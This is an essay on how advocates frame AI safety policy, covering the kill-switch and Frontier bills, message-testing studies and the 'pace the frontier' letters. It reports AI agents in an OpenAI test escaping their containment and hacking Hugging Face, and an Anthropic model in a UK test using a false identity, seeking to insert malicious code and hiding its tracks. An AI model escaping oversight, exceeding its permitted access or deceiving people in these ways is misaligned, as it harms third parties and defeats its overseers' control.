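During a security test, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks without constant human direction) escaped the environment meant to contain it and set off a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code for AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July 2026. Later accounts described a swarm of agents rather than one. OpenAI said that the test prompts models to look for advanced ways to break into systems. The attempt at hacking was therefore predictable, but the agents' escape and their hack of a real company were surprising.

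Two days later, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Lieu cited the incident almost directly, calling the bill a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails".

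The Frontier Act arrived on the same day, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) records that it came from a draft released on 4 June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The incident therefore cannot have inspired the bill's main ideas, and Reuters linked the two only by their timing. Senator Mark Warner had also proposed, before the disclosure, that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. Afterwards, he called the incident "precisely why" such testing was needed. The incident gave Warner, and perhaps Obernolte and Trahan, a reason to press for prompt action on an existing proposal.

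Its use continued into the autumn. In September, two other House members cited it when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards body develop ways to discover and control AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

The two July bills differ in what they ask of companies:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Frontier Act |
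|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Keep the ability to stop a system; report incidents within 15 days | Publish plans for severe risks; report incidents; undergo independent audits |
| Emergency power | The Department of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Committee | Homeland Security | Energy and Commerce |

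Neither bill had become law by late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ended, and House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, but the bill was still in committee when Broadband Breakfast published *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) on 26 November. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the Frontier Act and a December vote on a combined package. The bill as introduced would stop states from adding new duties on audits, incident reports and risk transparency. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more, but no revised text had appeared a week later.

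Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. The Democrats will then control both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This might help both bills or encourage the new majority to write different ones. The incident led legislators to take a public stance within two days, but four months later they had not produced a binding rule.

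The Kill Switch Act also fits the incident badly. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the act counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

The test rule has a similar gap. It applies before release, but the breach happened earlier, during the developer's own tests. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of AI agents, and it supports rules on how developers run their tests. It supports an independent check before release less directly, and an advocate should admit this before an opponent points it out.

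### Who should deliver the warning

Company heads know their systems and seem to have strong commercial reasons to play down the danger. When several of them called for slower development in September 2026, their statements were an obvious choice for advocates to quote. The statements also revived the charge that such warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. *National Review*, quoted in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, suspected a different motive. It distrusted "early movers who call for government regulation" because the government might entrench them as "virtual utilities".

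The *Financial Times* thought the executives' rivalry made them more believable, since they had been competing furiously to advance AI and were now asking to back off. President Trump, who called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", dismissed their appeal by asking when leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". An advocate could ask the same question to argue that the executives were sincere.

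This reply is stronger against the advertising charge than against *National Review*'s charge. A company gains little by admitting that its agents broke into someone else's systems. But a large company may sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The test rule covers only frontier developers, so it would spare most small companies, though it could still burden a newcomer trying to catch up. Citing company heads for admissions about their own systems is safer than citing them for advice on what the law should say.

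Scientists have less money at stake, but opponents can find scientists too. A reader commenting on an essay by Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, gave the example of the US debate over the 1963 nuclear test ban. Scientists used their expertise to argue for the treaty, and equally qualified colleagues questioned whether it was feasible or worthwhile. The dispute weakened the case for the treaty and the scientists' reputation for objectivity. AI scientists have the same problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity as a whole. Scientists will be harder to contradict on narrow points, such as whether current tests can detect a given behaviour.

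Employees who resign combine inside knowledge with a visible sacrifice. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic and accused that company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 172 million views. He also wrote that people working in AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". This is valuable testimony about what they believe, and it makes the advertising charge look implausible. But like the 2023 extinction statement, it leaves out how AI could kill people.

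Other insiders gave numerical estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at above 10%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The conditions differ, so the estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but a legislator who hears both may conclude that nobody knows how large the risk is.

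It is hard to tell from these events which messenger works best. The executives spoke within days of Coxon, so nobody can separate his influence on Congress from theirs. The dial tests didn't compare kinds of speakers either, because Engagious replaced the executives with an incident rather than another speaker.

### Wording that gives AI intentions

Accounts of the Hugging Face incident often say that the agents "went rogue" or "conspired". Critics worry that such anthropomorphic language, which attributes human qualities to something that is not human, misleads the public about what AI is.

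Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026, and 815 remained after the researchers excluded those who scored poorly on a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Four packets explained either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. For each technology, one version used anthropomorphic language and the other did not. For example, one version of the language model packet stated that nobody understands "how they think", while the other used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them" instead.

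The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they pooled the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The outcomes included who is to blame for harm, whether humans could lose control and whether safety tests work. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive, so the experiment leaves some doubt about the question that concerns advocates most. It also tested only a single reading, and repeated exposure over years might have a larger effect.

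Ninety-seven people read a fifth packet, "Doomsday", which contained articles about catastrophic risks. They came away less positive about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000, overwhelming evidence) and less confident that tests can make AI safe (about 37, strong evidence). The result on loss of control was inconclusive. So the content of a text seemed to matter more than whether it used human-sounding verbs.

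This part of the experiment was weaker, though, because Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. The questions about safety tests also differed before and after the reading, so some of the shift may have come from the change in questions.

The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners not to describe AI as if it had "its own intentions, motivations, or agency", and to avoid metaphors in which it "thinks", "decides" or "knows". It argues that people who believe AI is intelligent in a human sense are more likely to accept harm as inevitable and to assume that nobody can intervene. Its toolkit recommends naming the people who design, train and deploy each system, and defines AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and uses them "to make predictions or support decisions". The toolkit includes no test data, and the pooled results of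 the experiment give some reason to doubt that wording alone has such a large effect.

The advice works well for many harms. When a hospital's software gives some patients worse care, it helps to ask who chose the data. Loss of control is harder to explain this way, because it involves a system doing something its developers did not choose. The toolkit suggests saying that AI "reflects the choices humans make", which is true of the decision to run OpenAI's test but misleading about the breach. A process that only supports decisions could not have broken into Hugging Face, so an official who has learned the toolkit's definition may find the incident baffling.

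Advocates can follow part of the advice by describing what the system and the people did, without mentioning motives. They might say, "OpenAI told its agents to look for ways to break into systems. The agents got out of the test and broke into another company." This wording still holds OpenAI responsible and doesn't require a view on whether software can want anything.

A longer explanation will probably need the word "goal", since the worry is that a capable system will keep working towards an objective in ways its designers would reject, including by getting around attempts to stop it. The advocate can define a goal as the result a system's actions tend to produce. This definition is less vivid than "wants", but an official can repeat it to an engineer without embarrassment.

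### The test rule for an official who wants to wait

Suppose a minister has said in public that companies should not mark their own work when other people could get hurt, and regards AI as a matter for next year. An advocate might say:

"You've argued that companies shouldn't mark their own work. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the test and broke into another company's systems. This bill would have an independent body check each new model before release, and a model that failed would go back to be fixed. Companies will release more models before next year."

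The first sentence amplifies a value the minister has already expressed. The next amplifies the belief that the harm is serious and names a responsible company. The description of the bill is included because a minister who sees no workable remedy has good reason to work on something else.

The advocate should add that the bill wouldn't have stopped July's breach, because the company was still testing the model, but that it would keep a model that behaved that way off the market. This admission makes the argument less dramatic. But if the minister learns about the limitation later from an industry lobbyist, the whole argument will look dishonest.

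### Fatalism, exaggeration and the single incident

Amplification fails when it strengthens one belief at the expense of another. Benford's disarmament activists lost confidence in action, and the Doomsday readers lost confidence in safety tests, which the test rule requires. This may not reduce support for the rule, since someone who thinks today's tests are poor might want an independent body to improve them, and Hou and colleagues did not ask about policies. But an advocate who uses frightening material should immediately explain what a test can detect and what happens to a model that fails.

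People also seem readier to act when a specific decision is imminent. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a petition in a small Pennsylvania town with the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. About 300 people attended the protest in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed the petition and stopped a data centre. The essay attributes the difference partly to psychological barriers that Trippenbach and colleagues identified in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). The comparison is uneven because signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest. But the petitioners also had a specific decision to stop. Likewise, an official who wants to wait will find it easier to schedule a hearing than to respond to a warning about human extinction.

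Exaggeration is tempting because the true story is already dramatic. If an advocate says that an AI "decided to attack" Hugging Face but omits that OpenAI had told it to look for ways into systems, a critic can easily reply that the AI did as it was told. The listener may then also discount the AI's escape, which is the part that matters. The word "imminent" also needs care, because some experts who take long-term risks seriously would still reject it.

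Relying on one incident may also affect whom officials blame. In the political scientist Shanto Iyengar's experiments on news about poverty, people who watched stories about individual cases were more than twice as likely to blame the poor themselves, rather than society, as those who watched broader coverage. A story about one company's failed test could lead an official to blame that company and leave the law alone. Vice President JD Vance came close to this response when he told developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Naming a company may make the argument resonate, as Ketelaars's findings suggest, but it also gives the official a reason to leave the matter to that company.

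The Week reports that in a test by a UK government agency, an Anthropic model took on a false identity, tried to persuade a person to put malicious code into publicly available software, and hid its tracks when it failed. An advocate who cites both this case and OpenAI's can argue that the problem is wider than OpenAI, and will still have an argument if OpenAI fixes the flaw that its agents used.

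## Extension: adding jobs, children and other present harms

A legislator who thinks an AI safety proposal doesn't concern their constituents may understand the danger and still have no reason to vote for it. In frame extension, advocates provide a reason by adding that legislator's priorities to their own programme.

This tactic is easy to confuse with bridging, which leaves the proposal unchanged. Suppose a children's charity wants someone to check how chatbots respond to a child who talks about suicide. An advocate who points out that the test rule would create a body capable of running such checks is bridging. If the advocate instead writes the checks into the bill and promises to defend them, that is extension. The charity then has a stake in the bill and may bring the support of its members and its friends in the legislature. But if someone later offers to pass the bill without the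 checks, the advocate can't accept without betraying the charity.

### The message test behind "jobs and children"

Advocates who widen their case often add jobs and children, and Engagious put both in the opening part of its script. The fullest argument for doing so is *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues published in November 2025. They observe that years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement. They think this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI.

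On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on six themes in a survey of 1,063 people in the United States. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A message scores around zero if people pick it as best and as worst about equally often.

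| Theme | Result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People over 65 with adult children |
| Children | High, with the least variation between its three messages | Women; people over 65 with adult children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Often picked as least persuasive | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Often picked as least persuasive, largely because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
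| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth |

The abstract overstates the last result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but not among the youngest adults.

The researchers also name two audiences that they think advocates could mobilise most easily. Both come from an earlier survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), whom the researchers sorted into 20 segments by attitude. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated, use AI a lot, join protests more than most people, and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are older, more affluent and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe at work but worry about future generations, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. Extrapolated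 to the five countries, the two segments come to about 20 million and 31 million people respectively.

### Whether the test measures mobilisation

MaxDiff ranks messages well because it forces people to choose between them, whereas a rating scale would let them call every message important. But a person who has never signed a petition still has to pick a winner in all 15 questions, and those picks count as much as an experienced campaigner's. The jobs messages could therefore rank highest without persuading anyone to act. Like Engagious, the researchers had no control group, and they didn't measure whether anyone later signed a petition.

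Job loss was the most compelling theme, but the focus groups suggest that raising it may lead people to retrain rather than contact their representatives. Participants cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

The order also depends on which worries a survey includes. In the same month, Clearer Thinking asked 403 people about 16 worries, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. None of these was among the six themes in the MaxDiff test.

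A more basic problem for extension is that the test made respondents choose between a message about children and one about extinction, whereas an advocate who extends the case wants to use both. The scores don't measure whether a legislator drawn in by concern for children would go on to engage with the rest of the case.

An advocate of the test rule should probably still start with children, because testers can find out before release whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Such tests don't address job losses, since a model may pass every one and still replace half an accounts department. An advocate who also raised job losses would need another demand, such as retraining or a tax, with its own costs and opponents.

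### The charge that extinction talk is a distraction

Many of the people extension is meant to win over think AI safety advocates have drawn attention away from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called the extinction story a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The UK House of Lords has warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

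In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument, which holds that talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns the attention of companies and politicians towards future systems, at the expense of people whom AI is harming now. They accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but reply that the release of ChatGPT explains this more simply than the warnings do. They also point out that many academics and civil society figures signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the executives. One of the paper's contributors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so critics may not regard the reply as neutral. However, Nick Clegg made a version of the distraction argument while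 he was a senior executive at Meta, which counts against the view that only talk of existential risk serves the companies.

Some researchers on bias and discrimination also have a grievance about money and respect. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how they struggled for years to attract funding, then watched others "hijack" the conversation, including some who had dismissed their concerns as "pet issues". The two camps support many of the same policies, but an alliance is likely to be harder than that agreement suggests.

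### What happened when researchers tested the charge

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter. The third experiment used all three measures.

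Headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also made AI seem 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. That rating should have fallen if the headlines distracted individuals from those harms.

One result gave the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the third experiment, which was larger, the rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large and reliable one would probably have shown up. People in the third experiment also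 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The participants were members of the public who rated each danger separately soon after reading a few headlines, so they could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. A committee chair with four hearings left before the summer does have to choose, and a hearing about extinction may well replace one about deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An advocate can therefore tell a children's charity that extinction warnings don't seem to make the public care less about children, but it is unknown whether they make legislators do less for children.

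Advocates who extend their case may also face the opposite distraction, in which child safety pushes catastrophic risk off the agenda. The recent history of American AI bills gives them some reason to worry about this.

### The coalition that won 99 to 1

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax bill. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

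Its opponents wanted different things. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and worried about popular federal internet grants. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, but also wanted a national framework. Ed Markey, also a Democrat, told CNN (2025) that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires. Parents whose children had died from online harms lobbied against it too. AI safety groups also opposed it, but a senator could vote with them without considering catastrophic risk.

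This coalition was less solid than the margin suggests. A day earlier, Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the revolt, had agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's sponsor, to shorten it to five years. Cruz said the deal "protected kids and protected the rights of creative artists", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Blackburn then backed out, citing problems with the language. Without a deal, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium.

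If the deal had held, the parents and artists might have got what they wanted, while a state wanting to pass the test rule would presumably have had to wait five years. Cruz had found a way to split the coalition without giving up much, and others tried the same approach in 2026.

### The signatories who wanted one thing

An even more unusual group signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support.

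The Senate coalition had many demands that happened to require the same vote, whereas this statement had one demand and many reasons for it, from lost jobs and civil liberties to national security and extinction. Adding reasons without adding demands protects a proposal from dilution, because someone worried only about wages could sign but had no separate wage demand to settle for.

Signing a statement is also much easier than legislating. The statement takes no position on whether states or Congress should make the rules, so its signatories could disagree completely about federal preemption (a national law overriding state laws) and still agree with all of it. The 2026 disputes didn't test this alliance the way they tested the one in the Senate.

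### How the alliance fared in 2026

The anti-moratorium coalition held together when it had something to block. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, in return for regular audits of the largest developers. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an AI safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze.

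The coalition said less about what should replace the freeze. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted states to keep responsibility for children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) records both views and an industry representative's call for a single national standard. Fiefia and Butler had both opposed broad preemption, but a bill that satisfied one might not satisfy the other.

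The Frontier Act, which grew out of that draft, offered children's advocates much the same bargain as Cruz had. It bars states from imposing new duties, but its savings clauses, which list the state laws that survive, protect rules for minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A Utah bill shows which state rules the Frontier Act would block. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan, and also a child protection plan if their chatbots were popular and accessible to minors. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". If it had passed, the Frontier Act as introduced would have blocked its core provisions on safety, incidents and transparency but spared state rules for minors, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*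 (2026) explains. Trahan's November proposal to let more protective state laws stand would remove most of this problem. The coalition's pressure may have helped to produce that proposal, but the election that had just given her party the House may have helped too.

### What extension costs

Extension can dilute a demand even when every ally is sincere. Each new clause needs defending and gives more people something to oppose. When time runs short, sponsors tend to keep the clauses with the most popular beneficiaries. This puts clauses about future catastrophes at a disadvantage, because there are no bereaved parents to lobby for them.

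The added harms can also become the only ones the law addresses. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to tests before release, independent audits and liability rules, which officials could later use against catastrophic risks. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. But they warn that campaigns could get no further than parental controls and age restrictions. These measures would calm the public and let legislators truthfully say they had acted on AI, but they would not build any capacity to test models.

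Extension can also cause quarrels within a coalition. Robert Benford's *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993) separates arguments over what the problem is, what to do about it, and how to present it to the public. A coalition on AI can expect all three. Its members may disagree about whether harm comes mainly from social prejudice or from systems that nobody can control, and about whether to seek a federal test or defend state laws. The dispute over presentation may be the most bitter, because it is about honesty. Extinction campaigners may feel that leading with children hides the main point, and children's advocates may suspect that they are being used to gain access for another cause.

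That suspicion is reasonable if the advocates lose interest in the added harms once they have gained influence. The simplest protection is to add only harms they would work on anyway. Safety work and present harms may overlap more than the quarrels suggest. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found much work on the faults of current systems, such as their vulnerability to deliberate manipulation. They worry that presenting the field as a project to prevent extinction excludes people who already do safety work and creates resistance among those who doubt the predictions.

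### The test rule for a legislator focused on children

Suppose a legislator has spent years on children's online safety and has never mentioned AI catastrophe. After adding the charity's checks to the bill, an advocate might say:

"A company can give a chatbot to millions of teenagers before anyone outside the company has checked how it answers a child who talks about suicide. This bill would have an independent body check first. The same body would test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and whether it obeys the people running it. A model that fails any of these tests goes back to be fixed."

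The third sentence matters because a sponsor who never knew that the bill covered weapons and control has no reason to defend those tests in negotiations. Advocates will be tempted to drop it, since the legislator would probably agree without it.

Several friendly-looking amendments would leave the children's half working and disable the rest:

| Amendment | What the law would still catch | What would get through |
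|---|---|---|
| Cover only chatbots that minors can use | A companion app that encourages self-harm | A dangerous model sold only to businesses |
| Test only the finished product, not the model underneath | A chatbot whose filters fail with children | A dangerous ability hidden behind a good filter |
| List only harms to minors | Sexual or violent replies to a child | A model that helps to build weapons or ignores its operators |
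| Replace tests with notices and age checks | A company that posts no notice | Any model with the right label |

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on notices. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Advocates can check a draft law by asking whether a model that never harms children but could shut down a power grid would pass. If it would, the law no longer tests for catastrophic risk, regardless of its title or preamble.

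Advocates could make the halves harder to separate by putting them in a single test with a single pass mark, instead of the two plans in Utah's bill. But anyone who objects to either half would then have to oppose the whole, and the children's charity could lose the checks it wants because of a dispute about weapons. Advocates should tell the charity about that risk before it agrees to join.

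## Transformation: changing what the audience thinks the question is

Some officials think a safety rule would do more damage than the danger it addresses. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI, according to TechRadar's *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*. An official who believes this can fully understand the test rule and still oppose it.

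The other tactics do little here and can backfire. An advocate who bridges to national security reminds the listener of the rival. Amplification has a similar problem, because a stronger warning about what AI could do also makes it sound like a bigger prize. Extension adds children's safety to a bill, but the listener still expects the bill to hand victory to China. The obstacle is the listener's belief that delay means defeat, which advocates try to replace through frame transformation.

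### One judgement or a whole outlook

Snow and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transformation by how much of a person's thinking has to change. A domain-specific transformation changes how someone sees one area of life. For example, a person who once saw drunk-driving deaths as bad luck may come to see them as crimes while keeping all their other opinions. A global transformation gives a person a new framework for interpreting almost everything, as religious conversion often does.

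A senator who sees world politics as a struggle between America and China has probably voted on that outlook for years. Advocates of testing AI models before release should challenge the narrower judgement that testing would make America lose the struggle, because the senator doesn't need to trust Beijing to vote for testing.

The test rule looks like defeat only if the senator believes that China is close behind, that the test would take long enough for China to catch up, that whoever builds the most powerful AI first wins, and that the winner will be able to control that AI. Doubt about any of these beliefs weakens the objection.

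Between 2023 and 2026, the public argument over slower AI development shifted from "pause" to "pace". The shift shows that rewording a demand can help it considerably, but can also easily change what is being demanded. It doesn't show that anyone was converted, because different people launched the "pause" and "pace" appeals.

### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit.

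Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. The letter stated that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, but the Future of Life Institute had to repeat the point on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The word "pause" probably contributed to the misunderstanding, since it suggests a complete stop and the limits came later. No leading lab announced a pause in response, and Musk launched an AI company of his own that July.

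OpenAI had already written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to limit how quickly they increased the computing power used for new models. The signatories quoted this passage and replied, "That point is now." At least on paper, they disagreed with OpenAI more about timing than about principle.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance methods to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. "Automated" meant AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which they feared could move too fast for people to understand or control the results.

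The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. A rough estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

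The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes this support to how the employees drafted the letter. They distinguished preparing to intervene from intervening, chose "pace" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the threat of extinction. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to intervene.

They did not agree. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the world must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought an indefinite ban might become necessary, while a third colleague supported the letter but was "not in favor of stopping". OpenAI itself endorsed the letter but said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future", much as it had in 2023.

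Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had signed the pause letter, called "pace" a weasel word. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", because he thought the public would take it to mean models that break out of tests, while the signatories would take it to mean the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate and defends it as necessary to get the signatures. Such ambiguity may be reasonable in a petition, but it is riskier in a bill, because a legislator who votes for one meaning may feel cheated on discovering the other.

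### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) adopted the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and went further than they had, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that more capable agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe.

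He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

For the second step, Amodei wanted a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. For the third, he described four levels of agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He therefore kept the pause as a distant possibility, but insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

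Amodei said that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought "an extra year or two" would be very valuable. In Snow and colleagues' terms, this is a domain-specific transformation, because he changed his mind about the value of extra time but kept his belief in AI's benefits and in the need for democracies to lead.

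Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). This time he left out "at some point". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

Musk posted "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He therefore conceded very little to the essay's call for a slowdown. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

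The New Indian Express' columnist observed that the endorsements specified no rate and required nothing of the endorsers. A call to "pause" can be answered yes or no, but any speed counts as a "pace", including the current one, so an executive can agree with the word "pace" and carry on as before.

### How much was new wording

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Employees' letter, July 2026 | Amodei's essay, September 2026 |
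|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | All AI labs | The US government, in support of an international effort | Each frontier developer, then companies in democracies, then governments |
| Action | Stop training systems above GPT-4 | Develop the tools for a later slowdown | Admit evaluators; agree on standards and limits |
| For how long | At least six months, starting at once | No period | No fixed period; a hoped-for gain of a year or two |
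| Under what condition | None for starting | If society needs time to deal with the risks | Companies take adequate time to make models safe, and evaluators confirm it |
| Enforcement | Public verification; a government moratorium as a fallback | None yet; the tools would have to provide it | Evaluators check; governments should make them compulsory and support the limits |

The employees' letter differs from the 2023 call for a pause mainly in its demand. The employees wanted preparation for a slowdown, which someone who opposed the 2023 pause could consistently support. It would therefore be wrong to call their letter a reworded call for a pause or to cite its signatures as support for pausing.

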